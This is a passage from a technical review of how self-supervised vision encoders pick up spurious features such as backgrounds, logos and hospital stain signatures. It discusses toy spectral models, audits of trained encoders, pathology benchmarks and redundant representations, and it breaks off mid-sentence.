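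The following weights are invented for illustration. Given one view, its partner resembles the same group with probability 0.70, the other class on the same background with probability 0.20, the same class on the other background with probability 0.08, and a group that differs in both respects with probability 0.02. If the four groups are equally common and appear in the order waterbird on water, landbird on water, waterbird on land and landbird on land, the normalised weights form the matrix

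$$\bar{A} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.70 & 0.20 & 0.08 & 0.02 \\ 0.20 & 0.70 & 0.02 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.02 & 0.70 & 0.20 \\ 0.02 & 0.08 & 0.20 & 0.70 \end{bmatrix}$$

To find what an encoder learns from this graph, HaoChen and colleagues replace the usual contrastive loss with one that is easier to analyse:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

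The views *x* and *x*⁺ form a positive pair, while *x*⁻ comes from an independently chosen picture. HaoChen and colleagues prove that minimising this loss amounts to approximating the matrix by the products of the representations. With *k* dimensions, the best approximation keeps the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector assigns a value to each node, and multiplying it by the matrix scales all these values by the same number, the eigenvalue.

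The pattern for background gives +1 to both groups on water and −1 to both groups on land. Multiplying the first row of the matrix by this pattern gives 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.80, and the other rows give the same value, with a minus sign for the groups on land. The 0.80 is the difference between how often the two views have the same background (90%) and how often they have different backgrounds (10%). The two views have the same class 78% of the time and different classes 22% of the time.

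| What the direction records | Pattern over the four groups | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same value for every group) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Background | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.80 |
| Class | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.56 |
| Whether the bird is on its usual background | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.44 |

A two-dimensional embedding keeps the constant direction and the background. It gives the mallard in the bamboo forest the same representation as a landbird there, so no later classifier can separate them. A three-dimensional embedding also keeps the class. If the two-dimensional embedding kept the class instead of the background, the squared error of the approximation would rise from 0.51 to 0.83, so minimizing the loss keeps the background even though the four groups are equally common.

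The background eigenvalue exceeds the class eigenvalue by twice the difference between the two connectivities, which in this example is 2 × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.24. If augmentation changed the background more often than it hid the bird, the class eigenvalue would be larger. Hamidieh and colleagues appear to swap the meanings of α and β between their definitions and their toy model, which makes the direction of this result easy to misread.

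In Xue and colleagues' theorem, features also compete for a limited number of dimensions, but their variance determines their rank. In the toy model, background and class have equal variance, and the augmentations alone determine which ranks first.

Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and real pictures fall into many more than four groups, so we can't conclude from the toy model that an ordinary encoder has too few dimensions to represent the class. The toy model's loss also doesn't force background and class into separate dimensions, because rotating the whole representation leaves the loss unchanged. The two coordinates of an equally good encoder could each mix background with class, and setting one to zero would then remove part of both.

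### When does a classifier use the background?

Hamidieh and colleagues add a corollary that extends the result to max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. But whether such a classifier relies on the background depends on which groups appear in its labelled data.

Apart from its constant direction, the three-dimensional embedding has a background coordinate of ±0.89 and a class coordinate of ±0.75, where each magnitude is the square root of an eigenvalue. If the labelled data contain all four groups, the waterbirds lie at (0.89, 0.75) and (−0.89, 0.75), and the landbirds lie directly below them, at a class coordinate of −0.75. The widest gap between waterbirds and landbirds is horizontal. A max-margin classifier therefore uses only the class coordinate, although the background has the larger eigenvalue, so the corollary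 does not follow in this case.

It does follow if the labelled data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. These two groups lie at (0.89, 0.75) and (−0.89, −0.75), and the max-margin classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to its size. For the mallard in the forest, the class contributes +0.56 to the score and the background contributes −0.80. The total is −0.24, so the classifier misclassifies it as a landbird. If the eigenvalues were swapped, the same classifier would classify it correctly.

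Shen and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from essentially the same graph because their labelled data was missing different images. They trained on sketches of both clocks and butterflies and tested on photographs. All the labelled images shared one style, so style could not help separate the classes, and the max-margin classifier again used only the class coordinate. Their result requires augmentation to change class alone, or style alone, more often than it changes both. With three dimensions, it doesn't matter which single change is more common.

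Data with a few exceptions fall between these cases. Shen and colleagues also analyse a probe that minimises squared error plus a penalty, η times the squared size of its weights. If this probe trains on labelled data with the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds, background and class contribute to its score in the toy model in the ratio 0.72η to 0.085 + 0.56η. The class contributes more when the penalty is weak, but when η exceeds about 0.53 the background contributes more and the probe mislabels the mallard. If the labelled groups are balanced, the background contributes nothing at any value of η.

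High spurious connectivity can still hurt a probe trained on balanced data. It shrinks the distance between the classes, so variation among real images is more likely to push some of them across the boundary. In a small embedding, it can remove the class information altogether. In both cases the representation encodes the bird poorly, which is a different problem from a classifier relying on bamboo when the representation encodes the bird just as clearly.

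### Measuring connectivity

Nobody can list every possible view of every image, so researchers estimate connectivity indirectly. Shen and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish augmented images from two groups and use its error rate as the estimate. If augmentation often makes the groups look alike, the classifier should make more mistakes.

They used two datasets in which each class appears in several domains, such as photographs and sketches in DomainNet. Domain here corresponds to background in the bird images. They trained classifiers from scratch on both datasets and, for DomainNet, also fine-tuned CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions.

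| Error rate when telling two groups apart (%) | Same class, different domain | Same domain, different class | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, trained from scratch | 36.58 | 21.43 | 19.55 |
| DomainNet, trained from scratch | 27.36 | 32.88 | 25.12 |
| DomainNet, fine-tuned CLIP | 4.58 | 1.44 | 0.54 |

Groups that differ in both class and domain are the easiest to separate in every row, as Shen and colleagues' theory requires. For spurious features, the important comparison is between sharing a domain and sharing a class, and on DomainNet the result depends on the classifier. Results from the classifier trained from scratch suggest that a shared domain connects images more strongly than a shared class, but results from CLIP suggest the reverse. Shen and colleagues warn that training from scratch may overestimate connectivity, because each classifier is trained on few images.

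Connectivity seems to affect what encoders learn. Shen and colleagues used a domain classifier to find the images that were easiest to assign to one of the two domains, which presumably connect the domains least. Pre-training on only those images lowered accuracy in the new domain by 4% to 16% compared with random subsets of the same size. A formula based on ratios of the estimated connectivities accounted for 78% of the variation in accuracy gains across 12 pairs of domains, though fitting two parameters to 12 points is a fairly easy test.

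Hamidieh and colleagues used a related method to measure spurious and invariant connectivity on standard spurious-correlation datasets. They fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's representations, counted its errors on augmented images, and concluded that common augmentations can make encoders ignore differences they should preserve. But they give no matching error rate for unaltered images, so some of the errors may occur because certain pairs of groups are hard to separate in CLIP's representation even without augmentation. The reversal on DomainNet is another reason to be cautious about rankings from a single classifier.

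### Re-sampling the groups

Hamidieh and colleagues tried to make SimSiam representations less dependent on the spurious attribute by re-sampling the groups while pre-training the encoders from scratch, so that rare combinations such as waterbirds on land appeared more often. Re-sampling did not consistently reduce the dependence, which is part of their case for LateTVG, a pruning method.

The toy model helps to explain why. Its groups are already equally common, yet background still ranks above class. To see what balancing changes, suppose the same augmentations act on data in which 95% of each kind of bird has its usual background. The weights above imply that a single augmented view resembles its own group with probability 0.827, the other class on the same background with probability 0.121, the same class on the other background with probability 0.048, and the other class on the other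 background with probability 0.005. The recalculated graph has eigenvalues of about 1, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.13. The direction with eigenvalue 0.84 mixes background and class, but it places the rare groups according to background. Telling the classes apart on a given background requires the direction with eigenvalue 0.16.

Balancing the groups raises that 0.16 to 0.56, but the background stays ahead at 0.80. In the model, re-sampling therefore helps an encoder with room for a weak feature but not one with room only for the strongest, and in both cases a crop of bamboo still contains no bird.

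The experiments are weak evidence about Waterbirds in particular, because the SimSiam encoders did little better than chance there and re-sampling had almost no useful representation to improve. Encoders pre-trained on ImageNet did far better. On Coloured MNIST, Hamidieh and colleagues give the baseline accuracy as 80.7% in one table and 75.4% in another. The lower figure looks like a slip, but the choice of baseline changes the apparent effect of re-sampling by more than five points.

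Waterbirds is also very small. If images are repeated so that each group makes up a quarter of the training examples, each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land would appear about 21 times per pass. Balancing the groups by discarding images instead would leave only 224 in total. An encoder trained from scratch may learn little from either set.

A more favourable result comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*. Their method needs no group labels. They noticed that SimCLR was slower to match the two views of images that go against a spurious correlation. During training, they therefore record the similarity *s* between the representations of each image's two views, average it over past passes through the data, and give the image a sampling weight of

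$$h(s) = \max\left(0,\; s^* - \gamma\,(s - s^*)\right)$$

The threshold *s*\* is a low percentile of the similarities across the dataset, and γ controls how sharply the weight falls as similarity rises. With *s*\* = 0.5 and γ = 2, an image with a similarity of 0.4 has a weight of 0.7, one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, and one at 0.75 or above is temporarily excluded.

Zhu and colleagues report better linear-probe accuracy than ordinary SimCLR on CelebA, on chest X-rays, and on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the type of image noise usually matches the label. They skipped Waterbirds because it has too few images for pre-training. Larger datasets, a different training method and weights that change during training could help explain why their results differ from those of Hamidieh and colleagues. The spurious features also differ, since gender, a patient's age and noise across a whole picture are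 not backgrounds that a crop can show without the object. The gains therefore support re-sampling against some spurious correlations, but the experiments don't test whether it can undo a tie between object and background that cropping creates.

### Recalling the object from the background

The graph implies that an encoder may associate a patch of background with the objects that usually appear near it. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) found that the association can be specific to a single training picture. They could often identify the object in that picture from a crop of its background alone.

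They split ImageNet's training images into three separate sets and trained one encoder on set A and another on set B. From a picture in A, they cropped the largest region outside the boxes marked around objects. They then searched the third set for the images whose representations were closest to the crop's, and used the most common label among them to guess the missing object.

B did not include the picture, so the accuracy of the encoder trained on B measures correlation. That accuracy was well above the chance rate of one in a thousand, since a crop showing a basketball player, for example, suggests a basketball. Any additional accuracy from the encoder trained on A indicates memorisation of that picture. Meehan and colleagues give two examples involving dams. When the crop contained part of a concrete structure, both encoders retrieved dams. When it contained only water, the encoder trained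 on A still retrieved dams, while the one trained on B retrieved things such as sea turtles and submarines.

Meehan and colleagues made most of their measurements on VICReg, a method related to Barlow Twins. For the 1% of pictures with the most confident guesses, nearly 95% of the guesses were correct. After 1,000 passes through the data, more than 15% of the pictures had labels that only the encoder trained on them could recover. By chance, fewer than 5% had labels that only the encoder not trained on them could recover, so they conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

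The effect is scored as the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of pictures where each is most confident. VICReg's score rose from under 10% to over 30% between 250 and 1,000 training passes, but hardly changed when the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images. The rise did not show up in the usual check for overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's accuracy on training and test images. Scores also varied widely by training method. BYOL scored 8.0 and SimCLR 10.0, close to the 8.9 of a supervised network, while VICReg and Barlow Twins both scored above 30.

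Those scores come from the projector's output *z*. Using the representation *h* instead greatly reduced VICReg's score, although Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training pictures from *h*. SimCLR's projector discarded rotation information that *h* retained, but the tie between a crop and its missing object is stronger in *z*. This makes sense because the loss acts directly on *z* to bring together two crops of the same picture.

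Memorisation needs a different explanation from correlation. In a graph of all possible pictures, a patch of plain water is connected to many kinds of object. In the training data, that exact patch appears in only one picture, so a thousand passes can pair it repeatedly with the same dam. A larger dataset adds more pictures with water, but none with that exact patch, which may be why adding data barely lowers the score.

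A memorised tie is not a spurious correlation, because it reveals nothing about the object in a new picture. The success of the encoder that had never seen the picture is better evidence that encoders link backgrounds to objects in general. Memorisation and spurious correlation can be difficult to separate. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared Meehan and colleagues' test with its own memorisation score for each image. Masked autoencoders scored higher than other self-supervised methods on the background test but lower on the new measure. The paper suggests that hiding most of a picture teaches the network a strong correlation between fragments of background and the object, which the background test counts as memorisation. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the test's comparison with an encoder trained on other pictures should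 remove correlations common to the whole dataset. *Captured by Captions* (2025) describes a version of the test for models trained on images and captions, and notes that it too must separate memorisation from spurious correlation.

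## Do trained self-supervised models rely on spurious features?

An encoder may link a patch of background to an object, but this causes errors only if a later classifier uses the link. A classifier can ignore much of what an encoder records, so evidence that a representation contains a spurious feature does not show that predictions rely on it.

### Decodable features and relied-upon features

A feature is decodable if a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can predict it from the representation. A classifier trained to predict a different label relies on the feature if changing only that feature in the image changes the classifier's predictions.

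A linear probe for two classes gives an image the score *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* holds its weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose that replacing the mallard's bamboo with water moves its representation from *h* to *h* + δ. The score then changes by

$$\big(w \cdot (h + \delta) + b\big) - \big(w \cdot h + b\big) = w \cdot \delta$$

Suppose swapping an image's background changes its embedding by δ = (2, 0). The background is then easy to decode, provided that little else affects the first dimension. With the same encoder, a bird classifier with weights (0, 1) gives the same score after the swap, while the score from one with weights (0.5, 1) changes by 1. Nearest-neighbour comparisons don't use these weights, so the background can still determine which images count as similar even when it doesn't affect a probe's score.

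### How BiLRP splits a similarity

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues audited several pre-trained encoders. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its owner. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement from BIFOLD, where several of the researchers work.

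Their main tool, BiLRP, explains why an encoder represents two images as similar. It measures similarity by the dot product of the representations, $\sum_k h_k(x)\,h_k(x')$, and builds on an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with one output of a network and works backwards. At each layer it divides a neuron's value among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. For dimension *k*, this gives each input region *i* a share $R_i^{(k)}(x)$, and the shares add up, at least approximately, to $h_k(x)$. BiLRP multiplies the shares from the two images and adds the products over all dimensions:

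$$\mathrm{BiLRP}_{ii'} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\, R_{i'}^{(k)}(x')$$

The result is one number for each pair of regions, with one region from each image. In an invented example, two pictures of garbage trucks, A and B, each have a logo in the corner, and the representation has two dimensions.

| Region | Share of dimension 1 | Share of dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in A | 1 | 2 |
| Logo in A | 2 | 0 |
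| Truck in B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logo in B | 1.5 | 0 |

The representations are (3, 2) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 8. The two logos contribute the most, 2 × 1.5 = 3. The two trucks contribute 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the mixed pairs of truck and logo contribute the remaining 2.5.

Unlike a test for a known feature, BiLRP can reveal a logo that nobody suspected. But its output depends on the rule for dividing up each neuron's value, and the published examples show only selected image pairs. Even when a similarity rests on logos, a classifier may not use them. A linear classifier's score can be written as a weighted sum of similarities to its training images, and positive and negative weights can cancel the logo's contribution, so showing reliance requires testing the classifier itself.

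### Text in X-rays, logos on trucks and people holding fish

The first test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All 272 positive training images and 168 negative ones came from a collection hosted on GitHub. Another 2,552 negative images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An X-ray's source therefore strongly predicted its label.

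In the preprint, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. It classified every NIH test image correctly but mislabeled about 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as positive, a false-positive rate of 40% (95% confidence interval roughly 21% to 61%). All 70 positive test images came from GitHub, and 45 of the 70 negatives came from the NIH, so a classifier that labeled every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would have scored 82.1%, only 6.5 percentage points lower.

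Kauffmann and colleagues show pairs of COVID-positive X-rays in which BiLRP traced much of the similarity to text-like annotations on the scans. LRP applied to the classifier also highlighted annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that counted as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub tend to carry different marks, which would explain the false positives. But the researchers did not retest the same scans with the text erased, or run the task with another encoder. Because the labels were so closely tied to the source of the images, even a better representation might have produced a flawed classifier.

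The next two tests used subsets of ImageNet, with eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. All the encoders were ResNet-50 networks, and the supervised baseline had learned from ImageNet labels.

| Accuracy (%) | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
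| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck test gives the clearest evidence of reliance on a spurious feature, because it changes only the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo like those in the garbage-truck class to all 400 test images, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 images. On these altered images, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Removing the ten CLIP feature maps that responded most to text restored accuracy to 85.0%. The starting accuracies in the supplement's text differ somewhat from those in its table, but CLIP loses nearly five points in both.

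The fish test is harder to interpret. Many photographs of coho salmon and tench show someone holding the fish, and BiLRP analysis showed that people contributed heavily to the similarities computed by CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. To test the effect on classification, Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to select test images containing people, then reweighted the classes so the most common ones would not dominate. SimCLR lost 3.6 points and Barlow Twins lost 7.5, while the supervised network lost 2.0.

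This procedure selects different photographs instead of removing people from the same ones, so the fish themselves may be harder to recognise. SimCLR did equally badly on images with and without people, and the supervised network did worse without people. Only Barlow Twins was clearly worse when people were present.

The pattern of errors is stronger evidence that the models rely on spurious features. SimCLR and Barlow Twins each assigned more than 70% of their misclassified images of fish with people to the six classes where people are most common, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network. After accounting for their different error rates, SimCLR wrongly assigned at least 15% of all images of fish with people to those classes, compared with about 9% for the supervised network.

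### The learning method and the data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects arise more from the learning method than from the data. They suggest that people in the centre of a photograph help SimCLR and Barlow Twins match views because they survive cropping, while text and faces help CLIP match images with captions. CLIP and SimCLR respond differently to logos, which fits this account, but they also trained on different images, so the data could explain the difference too.

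SimCLR and Barlow Twins are more closely matched to the supervised network, since all three presumably trained on ImageNet. However, the supervised network had already learned these fish from their labels, so its stronger fish features could come more from those labels than from any general advantage of supervised training. The labelled data also matter in every case. For example, a logo helps a truck classifier only because ImageNet's garbage trucks often have one.

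Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, compared vision transformers that differed only in training method or only in training data. These networks divide an image into patches and combine information from them using weights called attention. A self-supervised DINO transformer placed 68.9% of its final-layer attention inside the boxes around birds in Waterbirds, while a supervised transformer with the same architecture and ImageNet training images placed 39.4% there. The training method made a large difference, in this case favouring self-supervision. The data can matter just as much. Between two versions of CLIP trained the same way on different collections of images and captions, with the same architecture, the point of highest attention fell inside the box for 81.5% of images with one and 17.2% with the other. Attention indicates where a network draws information from, but it doesn't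 establish what a classifier relies on.

Studies of image traces that people can hardly see provide more direct evidence about the role of data. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that camera model and JPEG compression influence which images an encoder represents as similar. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then tested in *Invisible Shortcuts* whether correlations in the training data cause this sensitivity.

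They defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. Each training image received its class's combination with probability *p* and a random one otherwise. At *p* = 0, compression was unrelated to class, and at *p* = 1, every image in a class had the same compression.

They measured decodability with a linear classifier trained to predict the JPEG setting. To measure interference with predictions, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier in two situations. In the first, reference images of the correct class shared the test image's compression and images of other classes did not. In the second, these roles were reversed. The measure, which they call distraction, is

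$$\Delta = \left| A_{\text{pos-same}} - A_{\text{neg-same}} \right|$$

where the two terms are the accuracies in the first and second situations. If accuracy is 80% when correct matches share the compression and 70% when wrong ones do, the distraction is 10 points. An encoder whose similarities ignored compression would score zero.

In ResNet-50 networks trained with labels, both measures rose with *p*. Accuracy on ordinary images fell when the correlation was strong, so the networks had learned less about the objects. Information about resizing and cameras also became easier to decode, although the experiment manipulated only compression.

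A feature can be decodable at one stage of a network and largely discarded later. In networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet, the JPEG setting became easier to decode over the first three of five blocks and then harder. In networks they trained on strongly correlated data, it kept getting easier to decode up to the last block.

They also trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The association between a photograph's topic and its camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 in the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained on the most strongly correlated set consistently showed the highest distraction, but the results for decodability were less clear. The sets also differed in their mix of topics, so this test isolates the effect of correlation less cleanly than the ImageNet test.

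These experiments show that changing only the training data can make a model sensitive to a spurious feature, so it is hard to treat data as secondary. But they used labels and captions, so they don't show how strongly the same correlations would affect SimCLR or DINO. Stojnić and colleagues say that the DINO family is less sensitive because it has no semantic targets. They say it is not immune, because traces shared by two views still help to match them. Augmentation could also explain the difference. DINOv2 uses colour changes, blur and greyscale, and adding the same three augmentations to supervised training greatly reduced a ResNet-50's sensitivity.

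### Planted symbols in chest X-rays

The best case for self-supervision reducing reliance on spurious features comes from *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022). Palepu and Beam planted a shortcut in a large collection of chest X-rays by giving each of five medical conditions its own symbol. In 81% of training images, they added the symbols for the conditions the patient had. In 9%, they added the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have, and the other 10% had no symbols.

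They trained one ResNet-50 on the condition labels and another, using a CLIP-style loss, to match X-rays with radiology reports. Both started from the same kind of ImageNet pre-training. They then fine-tuned both on a small set of clean X-rays from a second collection and tested them on 234 others. In one version of the test, the symbols appeared only on X-rays of patients with the condition, as in most of the training data. In the adversarial version, they appeared only on X-rays of patients without it.

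Palepu and Beam measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the classifier ranks every such pair in the wrong order.

| Average AUC after training on X-rays with symbols | Clean test | Symbols on patients with the condition | Symbols on patients without it |
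|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Image–text, before fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image–text, after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

After fine-tuning, the supervised network's predictions still followed the symbols almost perfectly, while the image–text network's often did not. Networks trained without symbols scored about the same whether or not the test images had them, so the symbols' effect did not come simply from hiding the lungs. Palepu and Beam suggest that training a network to match detailed reports links symbols to diagnoses less strongly than training it to predict yes-or-no labels.

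However, the fine-tuning treated the two networks differently. The supervised network kept its final layer, which had already learned to use the symbols. Clean X-rays contain no symbols, so fine-tuning on them provided little training signal against using them. The image–text encoder received a new final layer, trained only on clean X-rays. The symbols may have remained just as decodable from the encoder's output, but this training did not reward the new layer for using them. Giving the supervised encoder a new final layer too would have made the comparison fairer.

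The results before fine-tuning avoid this problem but have another. The image–text network had no classifier at that stage, so Palepu and Beam compared each X-ray's representation with the average representation of 50 reports for each condition. The network's adversarial AUC of 0.165 is better than 0.001 but far below chance, so it also relied heavily on the symbols. Its AUC on clean images was also much lower than the supervised network's.

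The experiment therefore supports a limited advantage for image–text training over training on labels. It didn't include an encoder trained on images alone. The advantage is consistent with the audit's finding that PubMedCLIP's similarities depend on text, since an encoder can rely on a shortcut less than a supervised network does and still make errors because of it.

### How do current encoders handle backgrounds?

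Rammohan and colleagues tested frozen DINOv2 encoders on several datasets with spurious backgrounds, including Spawrious, where backgrounds are correlated with the labels in training but mislead a classifier at test time. Their smallest encoder, ViT-S, has 21 million parameters, and ViT-G has 1.1 billion. They compared an ordinary linear probe with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on data where every group is equally common.

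| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-S, ordinary probe | ViT-S, balanced groups | ViT-G, ordinary probe | ViT-G, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 | 74.9 | 77.7 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 49.9 | 52.4 | 73.9 |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0 | 54.5 | 76.8 | 74.2 |

The Waterbirds results for ViT-S show the difference between decodability and reliance. Both columns use the same encoder, but balancing the groups cuts the worst-group error from 27.3% to 9.6%. The representation already held enough information to classify most of the birds that the ordinary probe got wrong. The two probes trained on different sets of labelled images, so balance may not account for the whole difference.

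On the harder version of Spawrious, the balanced probe on ViT-G still misclassifies about a quarter of the worst group, and on MetaShift balancing doesn't help. Either the core features in those representations are too weak or the labelled data are still inadequate, but the experiment can't show which.

ViT-G scores 92.8% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained from an ordinary supervised classifier in 2019. The two models also differ in architecture, size and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to self-supervision alone. Even so, claims that self-supervised encoders generally fail on Waterbirds are out of date.

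The size comparison also shows why attention maps are a poor guide to reliance on spurious features. ViT-S places 82.0% of its attention inside the boxes around the birds, and ViT-G only 60.8%, yet the ordinary probe has much better worst-group accuracy on ViT-G. The larger encoder seems to use more of the background while also representing the bird well enough for the probe to classify it.

Backgrounds can also mislead a model that was not trained on skewed labels. Rammohan and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to classify Waterbirds by comparing each image with captions naming the two kinds of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 46.9%, and it rose to 64.5% when they cropped each image to the region with the most ViT-S attention. The crop removes much of the background but also enlarges the bird, so the gain is an imperfect measure of how much the model relies on the background.

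There is less evidence comparing several training methods under one procedure. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that spurious signals differed between supervised, DINO and masked-autoencoder transformers. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) includes results for four encoders, using probes trained on one random image per class. DINOv2 was the most accurate on Spawrious, at 68.1%, but the least accurate on Waterbirds, at 57.1%. These results can't establish a ranking because the probes were trained on so few images and standard deviations were as large as 13 points.

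*DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv3, the family's newer version, scores 10 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, and 13 points higher on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. These benchmarks test general robustness and don't manipulate a known spurious feature, so a higher score could come from better object features, less reliance on context or both.

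### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology is a practical case where the spurious feature is known and common. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so their slides show recognisable signs of where they came from. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that self-supervised learning rewards recurring structure of any kind, so the representation encodes these technical differences along with the biology. The risk of misdiagnosis grows when most cases of a particular cancer come from one hospital.

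*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten publicly available encoders and found that all of them strongly represented the hospital of origin. Classifiers could predict the hospital more accurately than the tissue source or the type of cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an accuracy of 93% to 99% for all but one encoder.

These accuracies show only that the hospital is decodable. Some of the signal could be biological, since hospitals may treat different patients. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* provides stronger evidence by tracing classification errors to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. The shared hospital had helped make the images look alike, leading the classifier to assign the wrong cancer type.

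The same work introduced a robustness index, which measures how strongly the representation encodes biological features relative to hospital features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1.0, the point at which biological features begin to dominate. Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 encoders, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877, and found none fully robust. The two studies seem to use different scales, so the lower maximum doesn't mean that encoders became worse.

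In the later evaluation, encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the signatures by standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations for differences between hospitals. Using both corrections did not eliminate the drop in performance across hospitals. So either the signatures involve more than stain colour, or the corrections left some of the stain colour differences behind.

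PathoROB, the benchmark that grew out of this work, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its index measures whether an image's nearest neighbours in the representation tend to share its biology or its hospital, so it is closer to a test of image search than of a trained probe. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses PathoROB to evaluate ten encoders, including Virchow2 and UNI2-h, so hospital signatures remain an active problem for current models.

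Comparisons among pathology encoders also lack a matched supervised baseline. They show that self-supervised encoders pick up hospital signatures, but not whether training with labels on the same slides would have avoided this. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* compared 20 encoders on three benchmarks and found that their rankings matched closely (correlation of about 0.90), so the differences between encoders are fairly stable.

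Most of this evidence concerns tiles, the small squares into which software cuts a slide. A diagnosis usually depends on the whole slide, so a second network, the aggregator, combines the tiles' representations. The aggregator could average out a hospital's signature or amplify it. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* tested four slide-level models on prostate biopsies, but *HERO* (2026) argues that the field still lacks slide-level tests across institutions on tasks such as predicting how a patient's disease will develop.

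## Why do redundant and entangled dimensions make a spurious feature harder to remove?

The simplest way to remove hospital signatures from a pathology encoder, or bamboo forests from a bird encoder, is to find the dimension that encodes the unwanted feature and set it to zero. This works only if no other dimension encodes the feature and the zeroed dimension holds nothing the task needs. Trained encoders often fail both conditions. In a redundant representation, several dimensions hold overlapping information, so zeroing one leaves information about the bamboo in the others. An entangled dimension responds to more than one feature, so zeroing it to remove the bamboo also removes information about the bird.

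### Copies of the same feature

Suppose 10 of a representation's 512 dimensions are exact copies of a background feature, and a random mask sets each dimension to zero with probability 0.2. On average, 8 copies remain. The chance that the mask removes all 10 is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If a linear probe gave each copy a weight of 0.1, retraining can raise the weights on the 8 remaining copies to 0.125 each, so that the probe uses the background exactly as before. Li and colleagues motivate MetaMask with similar random masks.

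Real copies are noisy, which makes redundancy useful to the encoder and harder to undo. Suppose each copy equals the background feature *s* plus independent noise with the same variance as *s*. The best linear prediction of *s* from *n* copies then explains *n*/(*n* + 1) of its variance.

| Copies left | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variance of *s* that a linear probe can recover | 91% | 90% | 89% | 83% | 50% |

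Removing any one of the ten copies lowers the recoverable share of the variance by about one percentage point, so testing dimensions one at a time would suggest that none of them matters much. Even a mask that removes nine of them leaves half the variance recoverable.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how much redundancy ordinary networks have. They kept a random subset of the dimensions in a network's final layer, trained a linear probe on that subset, and compared it with a probe trained on the whole layer. Their measure of diffused redundancy is

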